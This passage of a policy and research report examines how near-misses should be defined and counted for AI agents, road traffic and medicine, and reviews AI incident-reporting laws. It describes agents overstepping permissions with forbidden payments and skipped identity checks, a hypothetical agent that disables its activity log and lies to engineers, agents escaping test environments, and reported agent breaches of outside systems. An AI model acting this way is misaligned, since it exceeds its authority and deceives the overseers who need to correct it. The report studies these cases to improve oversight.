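But lost restrictions did not predict forbidden actions well overall. Across 40 combinations of model and team structure, the correlation was −0.26, so teams that lost more restrictions broke them slightly less often. This result depends on one model, Sol. Without its eight combinations, the published figures give a correlation of about +0.38. Lost restrictions may therefore be a modest warning sign for some models, but they are misleading for comparing a cautious model with a less cautious one.

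Agents also broke restrictions they had received intact. In the deepest hierarchy, Qwen3.7 Plus took forbidden actions in 33.5% of runs but lost the restriction in only 1.3%. So in at least 32% of runs, the judge found that an agent broke a restriction that was still intact, and counting near-misses would have given no warning of these violations.

### Whether a blocked action counts

Suppose an agent tries to make a payment that the user had reserved, and a monitor blocks it. The event is evidence both that the agent failed and that the monitor worked.

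The existing definitions don't fit this event well. The call-level audit in *PolicyGuide* leaves it out because the payment never went through. MasDrift counts the run as a near-miss if the restriction was lost before it reached the agent, but not if the agent had the restriction and ignored it, although many people would find the second case more worrying.

There is a good case for counting blocked actions as near-misses, because the agent would have done harm wherever the monitor was missing or switched off, and the company learns this without any harm occurring. Nuclear analysts would treat the agent's failure as given and ask how often the monitor would have missed it.

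Monitors also block legitimate actions. In one defence that Xu and colleagues tested, agents passed along a list of permissions that each could shorten but not extend. Agents then attempted at most six forbidden actions per model configuration, but the defence blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required, because agents had removed permissions that others later needed. Nearly all of these blocks would be false alarms if counted as near-misses. Similarly, when Kang and colleagues hid the conversation between customer and agent from their verifier, it let no changes through in any of the 104 runs that called for one.

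The count also depends on whether the software leaves a record of blocked calls in the transcript. PolicyGuard removes the attempt, whereas ToolGuard leaves a visible error message. Two companies with equally error-prone agents could therefore report very different counts.

It would be sensible to log blocked actions separately and note what stopped each one and whether a reviewer agreed it was forbidden. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a tool for checking transcripts that uses a similar distinction. The tool grades a forbidden step in a workflow by whether it succeeded, the agent tried it and then corrected itself, or something caught it beforehand.

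### Reading luck as success

Recording a near-miss does little good if people take it as proof that the system is safe. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of a space mission, who made the same decisions in every version. Participants rated the manager about as highly when the mission survived by luck as when nothing went wrong, and lower when it failed.

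In another experiment, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone had the same information about the danger.

When nobody knows how dangerous something is, it can be reasonable to take some comfort from a lucky escape, because surviving is evidence that the danger is smaller than feared. But the participants already knew the odds, so a lucky escape gave them no such evidence. If an agent cancels bookings without checking the date, a hundred good outcomes are mostly evidence that those hundred customers told the truth, so the agent still has no protection against a customer who lies.

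In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became more complacent when a near-miss was described as a disaster avoided, and more careful when it was described as a disaster that almost happened. Readers are likely to see a disaster avoided in "The monitor blocked an unauthorised payment", and one that almost happened in "The agent tried to pay a supplier without permission, and only one check stood in its way". A definition based on safeguards makes the second kind of report easier to write, because the reporter has to name what failed. However, the experiments mostly used imagined situations, so it is unclear how much the wording would affect engineers who see such reports every day.

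### Rules that protect nobody

If every skipped rule counts as a failed safeguard, unnecessary rules will produce false near-misses. AgentPex, a tool by Sharma and colleagues, extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks whether the agent followed them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a perfect outcome score in 58 customer-service runs, but it broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83%).

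Most of these violations were probably harmless. In 449 of the 723 violations across all of that model's runs, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. In 11 cases it did arithmetic without the required calculator, such as correctly adding $248 and $259. In another case it broke a rule against subjective comments by telling a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense".

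When people checked 13 of AgentPex's flags for violations of rules about the agent's replies, they agreed that all 13 were violations. Its precision was high for finding broken rules, but would be much lower for finding danger. More serious violations could easily get lost among the rest, such as the seven times o4-mini skipped a required identity check before changing a customer's account.

One remedy is to treat a rule as a safeguard only if someone can describe realistic circumstances in which skipping it would cause harm. The rule to check a booking date easily passes this test, because customers lie and misremember. The ban on writing a message alongside a tool call probably fails it. The calculator rule is harder to judge, because the sum was right this time but models do make arithmetic mistakes. Deciding what is realistic requires a rough estimate of probability, but a company has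 to make it only once per rule rather than for every event.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers separate mandatory rules from optional guidance in an agent's instructions. This separation would also help anyone counting near-misses, although a developer could shrink the count by labelling awkward rules as optional.

### Violations that no single step reveals

A workflow can also break a policy even when every step passes its own check. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 in losses over five years. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the account correctly passes the check and goes on to an automatic quote. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, which brings the total to $285,000, but the check has already run and no manager sees the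 account.

In a simpler case, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and $250 a day in total. It makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each is within the per-purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit.

In their most troubling example, a policy sends any insurance application with three or more significant problems to a senior reviewer. One application has four. The first agent resolves a mismatched address, the second removes a past loss as a duplicate, and the third decides that a discrepancy in floor area is too small to matter. Each judgement is defensible, but only one problem remains on the list, so the application never reaches the reviewer.

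If nothing bad follows, all three cases are near-misses in the ordinary sense, because a protection the company wanted did not operate, but a detector that examines one step at a time will find nothing wrong. Running the check last would fix the first case, but Kurady and colleagues point out that a workflow with several limits may have no single point where every total is final. They recommend recalculating the totals from the original records and checking the whole run. Their examples are invented, and three of the four authors use addresses at a company called RunCtrl, so the examples are better evidence that such failures are possible than that they are common.

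Sometimes the agent has no way to make the necessary check. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay information that only managers and personnel staff may see. Nothing available to the agent, including the file's name, reveals this restriction, so the agent shares the whole folder.

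Wu and Gong tested five models on 60 cases of this kind, and each committed the violation in at least 54 of them. A separate program with access to the hidden restrictions classified 93.0% of runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter that checked only content.

If the engineer never opens the pay file, the company was lucky. Rabinovich and colleagues' method would not detect this case, because it assumes that the agent has a tool for looking up whatever the policy depends on. The agent skipped no check it could have made. The fault lies with whoever gave it access to the folder but not to the restrictions.

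## Near-miss as what reporters and regulators decide to record

On the judgement view, trained people decide which events are near-misses by applying written criteria, because no formula covers every way things can go wrong. Time-to-collision (TTC) is useful because traffic engineers already know that cars collide, but an AI system can fail in a way that nobody has thought to measure. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was meant to fill in a practice government form and instead filed 20 visa applications on the real State Department website. A developer would probably not have set a threshold for that in advance, but anyone who read the transcript could see that it deserved attention.

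People also notice incidents that sensors miss, and different groups notice different ones. Wei and Heim cite a study of a hospital emergency room in which new incidents came to light most often through staff reports, but sometimes through patients, their families or the hospital's risk managers. They also cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most of those reports come through one central system, and at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7%. A reporting system for near-misses would probably capture a smaller share, because a bird strike often leaves a dent or a carcass and a near-miss usually leaves no such evidence.

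Judgement can fail badly without good criteria, so the choice of criteria matters a great deal. FAA reviewers missed close calls around Reagan National because they were mostly checking for broken rules. Experienced reviewers of near-crash videos often disagreed about severity, even with detailed instructions.

### Near harm, issues and hazards

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of AI failures, built from published reports that anyone can submit. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. For near harm, the system must have helped create a chain of events that "could readily have produced harm", and an external factor must have prevented the harm. That factor has to be independent of the system, so a built-in safeguard that worked as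 designed generally doesn't qualify.

When a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event is a near harm, but it usually isn't if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. When a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice, that is also a near harm, provided that someone has documented both the scam and the intervention.

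In the database, a near harm gets an incident number in the same list as actual harms. A separate class of "issues" covers vulnerabilities, recurring concerns and harms that have "yet to occur or be detected". An issue can have a report but no incident number, and under the guide, editors should not create a number just because the topic is important.

The rule about external factors makes sense for a public catalogue, which would otherwise fill up with automatic shutdowns. It probably also excludes cases where a company's own monitor blocks an agent's forbidden payment, even if that monitor was the last safeguard.

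The rule is harder to apply to human supervisors, because the guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and the organisation's workflow. A passer-by who cuts the power is clearly external, but an employee whose job is to approve each of an agent's payments might be part of the system. Editors have to decide, and they may depart from the guide's rules when following them would make a record less accurate.

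Wei and Heim also treat near-misses as incidents, but their working definition requires only that an event "could have" resulted in harm. They use "issue" for a hazard or a situation, so the word covers conditions that come before any event.

In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead defined an "incident" as an event that leads to harm and a "hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Under these definitions a near-miss is a kind of hazard, even though it happened at a particular time. The OECD runs a monitor that tracks both incidents and hazards.

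The three sets of definitions sort the guide's examples differently.

| Event | AI Incident Database | Wei and Heim | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker cuts power to a dangerous robot | Near harm, listed as an incident | Near-miss, so an incident | Hazard |
| Robot detects its own fault and shuts down | Usually not near harm | Unclear | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| Chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on | Usually an issue or a product error | Near-miss, if it could have caused harm | Hazard, if harm was plausible |

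Anyone comparing the number of AI "incidents" in two registers therefore needs to know whether each total includes near-misses. The criteria also include elements of the other views. "Readily" and "plausibly" are rough judgements of probability, and the worker who cuts the power is responding to an emergency.

None of these definitions helps if nobody outside the company hears about the event. Registers like the OECD's rely mainly on media reports, which the Federation of American Scientists says probably cover a small fraction of incidents. Laws can require developers to report the rest, but most current laws require a report only after harm has occurred.

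### California and New York

California's SB 53 gives developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition but allow only 72 hours, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Both take effect at the beginning of 2027.

Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* outlines the kinds of event that New York's definition covers:

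- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this causes death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in harm.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring.

Only deception can be reportable without harm. The other three cases require harm, through the words "results in" or an equivalent. If a thief copies a model's weights and the police recover them before anyone uses them, the developer has nothing to report under this definition. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) puts California's threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage.

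According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the rule on deception applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

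Suppose an agent on an ordinary coding job turns off its activity log and tells the engineers that the log is still running. An engineer notices within a minute, and nothing bad happens. This could be reportable if the developer concludes that the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the agent instead breaks into another company's computers without hiding anything from its developer, the rule on deception does not apply, although most people would find the break-in more alarming.

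Both states also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an "imminent risk" of death or serious injury. In New York, this shorter deadline applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, so an imminent risk does not by itself make a near-miss reportable.

New York's law once had a much broader definition, which counted an event as a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The recovered weights could have met that test, and so could a serious failure of safeguards that hurt nobody. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state then amended the law to bring it closer to California's. The amendment replaced "increased risk" with "results in", which took most near-misses out of the law.

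Some near-misses may still reach the state through developers' risk summaries. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, large developers must send the new oversight office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Developers only have to summarise their assessments there, so a general statement could easily leave out a single event.

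### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly "leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal also covered incidents that "might have led" to such outcomes, which would have included near-misses.

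Gomez and colleagues conclude that all four categories require harm, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. A company can breach a duty that protects people's rights before anyone has suffered a measurable loss, so such a breach might be reportable early. But a developer would first have to work out which legal duties apply and what a breach of each would look like in its data.

The Commission has issued guidance that counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance isn't binding, and that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, although OpenAI did report it.

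The Act also has a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show how they comply. It covers four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. Its measures include incident reporting, but the code can't change the Act's definition of a serious incident. A signatory therefore has to manage the risk of losing control of a model, but may have no duty to report an actual loss of control that does no damage.

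| Law | Words that decide | Reportable without harm? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Results in", or deception that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Only deception |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same | Only deception |
| New York's RAISE Act, earlier wording | "Increased risk of critical harm" | Yes |
| EU AI Act | "Leads to" | Mostly not |

Requiring harm makes a law easier to enforce, because a death or a destroyed building is easier to prove than a risk. The requirement works less well when the developer sees the dangerous event but not the harm. If a model gives a user instructions for making a weapon, the developer has the conversation on file but may never learn what the user did next, which is the information the rule depends on.

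### The American practices of October 2026

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that defines a near-miss. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for advanced AI.

The guidance first defines a "control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, and the actions need not affect anyone outside the company. An action does not count as uninstructed if an outsider tricked the agent into it, for example by hiding instructions in a web page.

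A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. Since a control incident does not require harm, a near-miss is two steps away from harm. An agent that escapes from its test environment and does nothing else has caused a control incident. If it finds a way out but a monitor stops it before it leaves, the event is probably a near-miss.

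This solves a problem that the state laws leave open, because the developer can usually see whether its own controls held. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is the weak point. Almost any capable agent with internet access can be expected to do something its operator didn't want at some point, so a cautious company could record a near-miss every hour. A company that waited for an "imminent" risk would record far fewer, and the definition allows either reading because it joins the two terms with "or".

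The agencies tell each organisation to set its own indicators, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, and defer further work on severity scoring. Until there is a shared scale, two companies with identical agents could report very different numbers. Even the agencies have described the terms differently. An NSA press release (2026) describes control incidents as involving actions "with real-world impacts", whereas the guidance includes events that never leave the company's own systems.

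The guidance gives companies voluntary channels for sharing information about incidents and near-misses with the three agencies. Hoefer reports that a White House task force, by contrast, said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. But Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, still lists sharing incident information as an area for future work.

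### A test of written criteria

Gomez and colleagues designed a flowchart of eight criteria for a reviewer to apply step by step when deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The reviewer first asks whether AI was a cause and whether another set of rules excludes the event. Some events then go straight to the top level, whether or not harm has followed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. For the rest, the reviewer considers related incidents, the type and severity of harm, and whether the effects cross borders or are irreversible.

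The last criterion covers near-misses. A "closely averted incident" produces an alert, one level below escalation, if it revealed a way of failing that affects other systems or countries. A frightening escape with a purely local cause would not qualify, because the criterion depends on how many others could learn from the event.

The researchers tried the flowchart on ten incidents. It escalated five, produced alerts for two and discarded three. One alert was for a platform for AI agents that had exposed its database, which caused limited harm but could have caused much more. Although the researchers wrote the criteria with near-misses in mind, the flowchart discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they themselves label a near-miss.

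The test also shows how much judgement remains. The flowchart's severity criterion requires severe harm, at level 4 or 5 on its scale. Two cases, one about non-consensual deepfakes and one about psychological harm from chatbots, met it when the researchers assessed many small events together, though neither reached level 4 in any single category by the scale's own numbers. The researchers recognised severe harm that the scale could not capture. That is a good argument for having people decide, but another team might have followed the numbers and reached the opposite result. Since the researchers wrote the criteria and applied them, the test does not show how often independent reviewers would agree.

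Grouping events could help with near-misses too. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. A hundred blocked payments may each be trivial, but if they all come from the same flaw in an agent, a reviewer should probably treat them as one serious near-miss.

### Whether reporting should be mandatory

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near-misses, as well as events during training, testing and internal use. Kara argues that existing laws missed the events that mattered most that summer. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold, and the public learned about such events only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the victims or the companies themselves.

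Beyond a duty to report, the brief recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses, rules on which data developers must keep, and follow-up to make sure they fix what went wrong. These additions matter because a near-miss report alone may contain little to learn from. Under the RAISE Act, a report needs only a date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

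The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, takes nearly the opposite position. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) accepts that near-misses can be relevant to safety but argues that voluntary sharing generally suits them better. Broad definitions could produce so many reports that serious ones are overlooked, and vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. Short deadlines could also force companies to explain an event before they understand it.

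The Forum also objects that if telling a competitor about a near-miss creates a duty to tell the regulator, a company may tell neither. According to Hoefer, a useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know. The company's lawyers may therefore remove the details that would help others. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the RAISE Act already gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

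These are reasonable objections, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports. Their alternative is also limited. Since March 2025, members have had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. An agent that skipped a safeguard without doing damage does not fit easily into any of these categories. The Forum says sharing has led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no examples or figures. The information has so far gone only to other members, so regulators and smaller developers don't benefit directly.

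Relying on companies to come forward has also produced long delays. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a public health-statistics portal, and then wrote to a general inbox.

### Two tiers, as in aviation

One way to answer both sides is to have a narrow, mandatory system for the most serious events and a broad, confidential, voluntary one for everything else. Wei and Heim found that a single system rarely works for both learning from failures and holding companies responsible for them, because people who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer what they know.

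Aviation uses both voluntary and mandatory reporting. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes, for groups that include pilots, flight attendants, controllers and technicians. Other reports are mandatory, such as those on loss of separation between aircraft. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests a similar pair for AI, with a mandatory federal repository and a channel that removes the reporter's identity. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) adds a third channel, for members of the public. The RAISE Act will let the public report critical safety incidents, though outsiders will seldom know about a near-miss inside a company.

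A mandatory tier can be narrow and still include events that hurt nobody, so the two tiers don't have to separate harm from near-misses the way the Frontier Model Forum's proposal roughly does. In aviation, a loss of separation between aircraft is reportable even if they pass safely, and international rules require investigations of some near-misses, without assigning blame. Similarly, countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

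For AI, mandatory reporting could sensibly start with the list of events that Gomez and colleagues escalate immediately. Developers can often observe these events directly, and the events should be rare enough for a regulator to read every report. If someone copied a model's weights to an outside server and the developer recovered them within an hour, the developer would have to report it. If a filter stopped an agent from opening a forbidden website, an engineer could report it voluntarily. The list will miss new kinds of failure, but the regulator could add any unfamiliar problem that kept appearing in voluntary reports.

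The voluntary tier is harder to get right. Few companies joined the railroad scheme, which suggests that confidentiality alone may not attract many participants. GovAI recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage candid, early reports. Such protection would have to be narrow, or a company could escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it first. Matias and Zhang note that many people run downloaded AI models, whose developers can't see what goes wrong, so the businesses that use these models also need a way to report.

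Even a well-run voluntary reporting system can't measure how often near-misses happen. A company that files 40 reports in a year may have worse agents than a company that files none, or it may have engineers who trust the reporting system more. A sudden rise in reports could mean the agents have become more dangerous or a manager has started encouraging people to report. Voluntary reports are good for discovering what can go wrong, but estimating a rate requires a count that doesn't depend on who chooses to report.

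## Does closeness predict harm?

A near-miss count can be free of reporting bias and still fail to predict accidents. The closeness and emergency-response views assume that small gaps and hard braking predict accidents. The safeguard view depends less on this assumption, because a skipped check may be worth fixing even if it doesn't predict an accident.

What a measure has to do depends on what people want from it:

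- To rank roads, drivers or AI systems by risk, those with more near-misses must also have more accidents.
- To predict the number of accidents, the relation between near-misses and accidents must also stay the same from one place to another.
- To show how to prevent accidents, near-misses must share their causes.

A measure can be useful for ranking risks without predicting how much harm will occur or offering a way to prevent it. For example, ranking road junctions by how much honking they have would probably put them in roughly the right order for crashes, since busy junctions have more of both. But nobody could calculate the number of crashes from the honking, and banning horns would not prevent any.

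### Drivers and roads with more near-crashes

The 100-Car study recorded only 68 crashes, or about one for every 11 near-crashes. Guo and colleagues found that each additional near-crash went with a 23% increase in a driver's expected number of crashes, so a driver with five more near-crashes than another would be expected to have nearly three times as many crashes. Some of this association may only reflect how much each person drove, because near-crashes are the only predictor in the published model.

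The study also counted any contact that measurably transferred energy, at any speed, as a crash. Scraping a barrier in a car park would qualify, so the result provides little evidence about deaths or serious injuries.

Roads show a similar pattern. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 stretches of road in California and 65,500 in Virginia. The braking data came from drivers using Android Auto, Google's in-car software. In both states, stretches with more hard braking per mile driven had more crashes per mile, after allowing for differences such as road type and ramps. One freeway merge near San Francisco had more than 70 times the average hard-braking rate for California freeways, and more than 80 crashes in ten years. Hard braking also showed up on 18 times as many stretches as crashes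 did, so it can help rank roads that have no crash history.

But the relationship was about ten times as strong in Virginia as in California, with coefficients of 0.23 and 0.02 on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate. If these are natural logarithms, ten times as much hard braking goes with about 70% more crashes in Virginia but only 5% more in California. A highway agency could use hard braking to choose which roads to inspect first, but Virginia's figures would give badly wrong crash numbers for California. The braking data covered only September 2025, so the comparison can reflect lasting road features such as an awkward merge but not recent changes in risk.

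### Whether near-crashes and crashes share causes

Guo and colleagues could not test causes directly, so they compared contributing factors such as drowsiness and icy roads. Crashes had an average of 2.04 factors and near-crashes 2.14, and no factor appeared only in crashes. This is fairly weak evidence that crashes and near-crashes share causes, since two events can have the same number of factors without having the same ones. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, crashes had more factors than near-crashes, 2.93 against 2.27.

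The ratio of crashes to near-crashes also changed with traffic density, bends in the road and the state of the road surface. It did not change significantly with weather, lighting, age or gender, but 68 crashes are too few to rule out a difference.

A changing ratio distorts any study that adds near-crashes to crashes to get more data. Suppose drowsiness triples a driver's rate of crashes but only doubles the rate of near-crashes. With 11 near-crashes for every crash, the combined rate will only slightly more than double. For every factor Guo and colleagues assessed, combining the data gave a more precise but lower estimate than crashes alone. They therefore treat the combined estimate as a lower bound, which is a sensible way to identify dangerous habits without claiming to measure the danger exactly.

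In the larger SHRP 2 study, measurements of the vehicle's motion before an event began, such as speed and braking, did not predict whether it would end in a crash. The best predictors were the manoeuvre the car was already making, such as a turn, and the evasive manoeuvre the driver made. This gives some support to the idea that crashes and near-crashes start in similar ways and then diverge, but it also suggests that early motion measurements are unlikely to tell them apart.

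The latest SHRP 2 analysis, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), compared 2,000 near-crashes, which reviewers had graded by severity, with crashes of four severity levels and with ordinary driving. It concluded that near-crashes are a useful substitute for crashes when studying events of moderate and high severity, but that extreme crashes, which matter most, need further work.

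### Six closeness measures on the same events

Lu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data*, tested six measures, including time-to-collision (TTC) and required deceleration, on 85 rear-end events from the 100-Car study. All but one were near-crashes. The researchers used drivers' braking to sort the events into 28 of high risk and 57 of lower risk, then tuned each measure until it flagged all 28.

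Recall was therefore perfect for all six, but precision was only 0.34 to 0.36. Flagging all 85 events would have given a precision of 0.33. TTC, which tied for the highest precision, still flagged 50 of the 57 lower-risk events.

Much of the low precision came from one event, in which two fast cars travelled close together at almost the same speed, like the tailgater whose TTC is infinite. To catch it, the researchers had to raise the TTC threshold to 4.5 seconds and lower the required-deceleration threshold to 0.35 m/s², about a tenth of the usual cut-off. Precision would surely have been better if they had accepted missing a few events.

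The comparison also used braking as its standard, so it shows how poorly the closeness view agrees with the emergency-response view. The sample included only one crash, so it cannot show whether either view predicts crashes.

### How extreme value theory forecasts crashes

Extreme value theory lets researchers predict the number of crashes without any crash records. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes an early use, in which Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) related right-angle collisions at urban junctions to post-encroachment time (PET). The method uses the distribution of PET in the closest encounters to estimate how often it would reach zero, which means a crash. Unlike a simple count of conflicts, this does not require assuming a fixed number of crashes per conflict. Extreme value theory also underlies one of the methods for forecasting rare model outputs.

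Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, applied the method to five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds, England. It works like this:

1. Take the lowest TTC from each encounter and put a minus sign in front of it, so that higher values are more dangerous and zero is a crash.
2. Choose a threshold and keep only the encounters beyond it. With a threshold of −1.1, the analyst keeps encounters whose TTC fell below 1.1 seconds.
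3. Fit a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to how far those encounters went past the threshold. Its scale, σ, describes how spread out they are, and its shape, ξ, describes how quickly the tail thins out.
4. Extend the curve to zero to get the chance that an encounter beyond the threshold ends in a crash.
5. Multiply that chance by the number of such encounters expected in a year.

If *u* is the threshold in seconds of TTC, the fourth step uses this formula:

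chance of a crash = (1 + ξ*u* ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

For one Leeds intersection, the researchers used a threshold of 0.8 seconds and estimated σ at 0.21 and ξ at −0.15. The formula gives a chance of 0.35%, or about 1 in 280.

Small errors in the shape parameter, ξ, can change the forecast a great deal. If ξ were −0.25 and nothing else changed, the chance would fall to about 1 in 195,000. When the researchers analysed five simulated hours separately, their estimates of ξ for this intersection ranged from −0.26 to −0.14. The threshold and σ also varied between hours, which can offset some of the difference, but the forecast still depends heavily on a part of the curve where there are no data.

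### A forecast against observed crashes

The encounters in Leeds were simulated. A traffic model trained on recordings of real driving produced five one-hour runs for each intersection, and Liu and colleagues made a crash forecast from each run and averaged the five forecasts. At the intersection with the most crashes, the forecast was 4.25 crashes a year, and police had recorded an average of 2.67. At another, the forecast was 0.49, and police had recorded an average of 0.33.

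All five forecasts fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the actual crash rates, but the intervals were wide because police had recorded only one to eight crashes at each intersection over three years. An intersection with one crash a year had an interval from 0.21 to 2.92. Forecasting 1.2 crashes a year everywhere would also have landed inside all five intervals, with an average error of 0.65 crashes, compared with 0.61 for the actual forecasts. Nobody would have known to choose 1.2 in advance, but the comparison shows that the test was easy to pass. The method did correctly identify the worst intersection.

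The result also depended on how the researchers combined the runs. When they pooled the encounters from all five hours and fitted one curve, only three of the five forecasts fell within the intervals. At one intersection, the forecast dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, even though the simulated traffic was the same.

The final step may also be flawed. The paper's formula scales the chance of a crash up to a year but does not multiply it by the number of close encounters, and the published parameters roughly reproduce the published forecasts without that number. Leaving it out would make the forecasts too low. But the formula also treats every hour of the year as if it were as busy as the simulated one, from 8 to 9 on a weekday morning, which would make them too high. Some of the agreement with police records may therefore be luck.

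### Whether the worst encounters are different

In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that closeness measures are reliable for ranking encounters by severity, but not for estimating the likelihood of a crash. Many encounters with a time-to-collision (TTC) under 1.5 seconds end safely, and they see no agreement on what counts as dangerous until TTC gets very low. They argue that extreme value theory does not solve the problem, because it relies on assumptions about the shape of the distribution's tail that are hard to check.

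If exactly one in every 10,000 such encounters ended in a crash, counting them would predict crashes very well, even though nearly all would end safely. But the ratio varies with the place, the threshold and the design of the study, as it did between California and Virginia.

Crashes may also begin differently from ordinary close encounters. Suppose an attentive commuter regularly comes within a second of hitting the car ahead but always brakes in time, while another driver keeps a long gap but looks down at a phone for four seconds. The phone user crashes, even though most of the short TTCs come from the commuter. A curve fitted to the commuter's encounters would describe how often an attentive driver brakes slightly too late, but this crash happened because the driver wasn't looking at the road.

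The 100-Car data suggest that this does happen, since drivers reacted much less often in crashes than in near-crashes. Statisticians who applied extreme value methods to these data found a severe mismatch between near-crashes and rear-end crashes.

The close encounters in the Leeds simulation were realistic enough to give plausible forecasts, but the crashes were not. At the worst intersection, the simulated cars crashed 27 times in five hours, a rate of 47,304 crashes a year. The crashes were probably unrealistic because the model had learned from many close encounters and very few crashes.

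Fitting separate curves for attentive and distracted drivers should help, but analysts would need to know who was looking at the road, and roadside cameras and radar rarely show that.

### A near-miss definition tested against deaths

Researchers have tested a medical definition of a near-miss against deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) counts a woman as a maternal near-miss if she survives a life-threatening condition during pregnancy, childbirth or the weeks afterwards. It identifies these conditions by 25 markers of organ failure, including shock, stroke and a transfusion of at least five units of blood.

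In *The WHO Maternal Near-Miss Approach and the Maternal Severity Index Model (MSI)*, Souza, Cecatti and colleagues (2012) tested how well the markers predicted death among 82,388 women at 27 Brazilian hospitals. All 140 women who died had at least one marker, so sensitivity (recall) was 100%. Specificity, the share of survivors who had no marker, was 99%. The other 1% were 770 women who had a marker and lived. These women are both the test's false positives and the near-misses the definition is meant to find.

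The risk of death rose with the number of markers.

| Markers | Women | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 402 | 0 |
| 2 | 148 | 3 (2%) |
| 5 | 59 | 19 (32%) |
| 10 | 20 | 13 (65%) |

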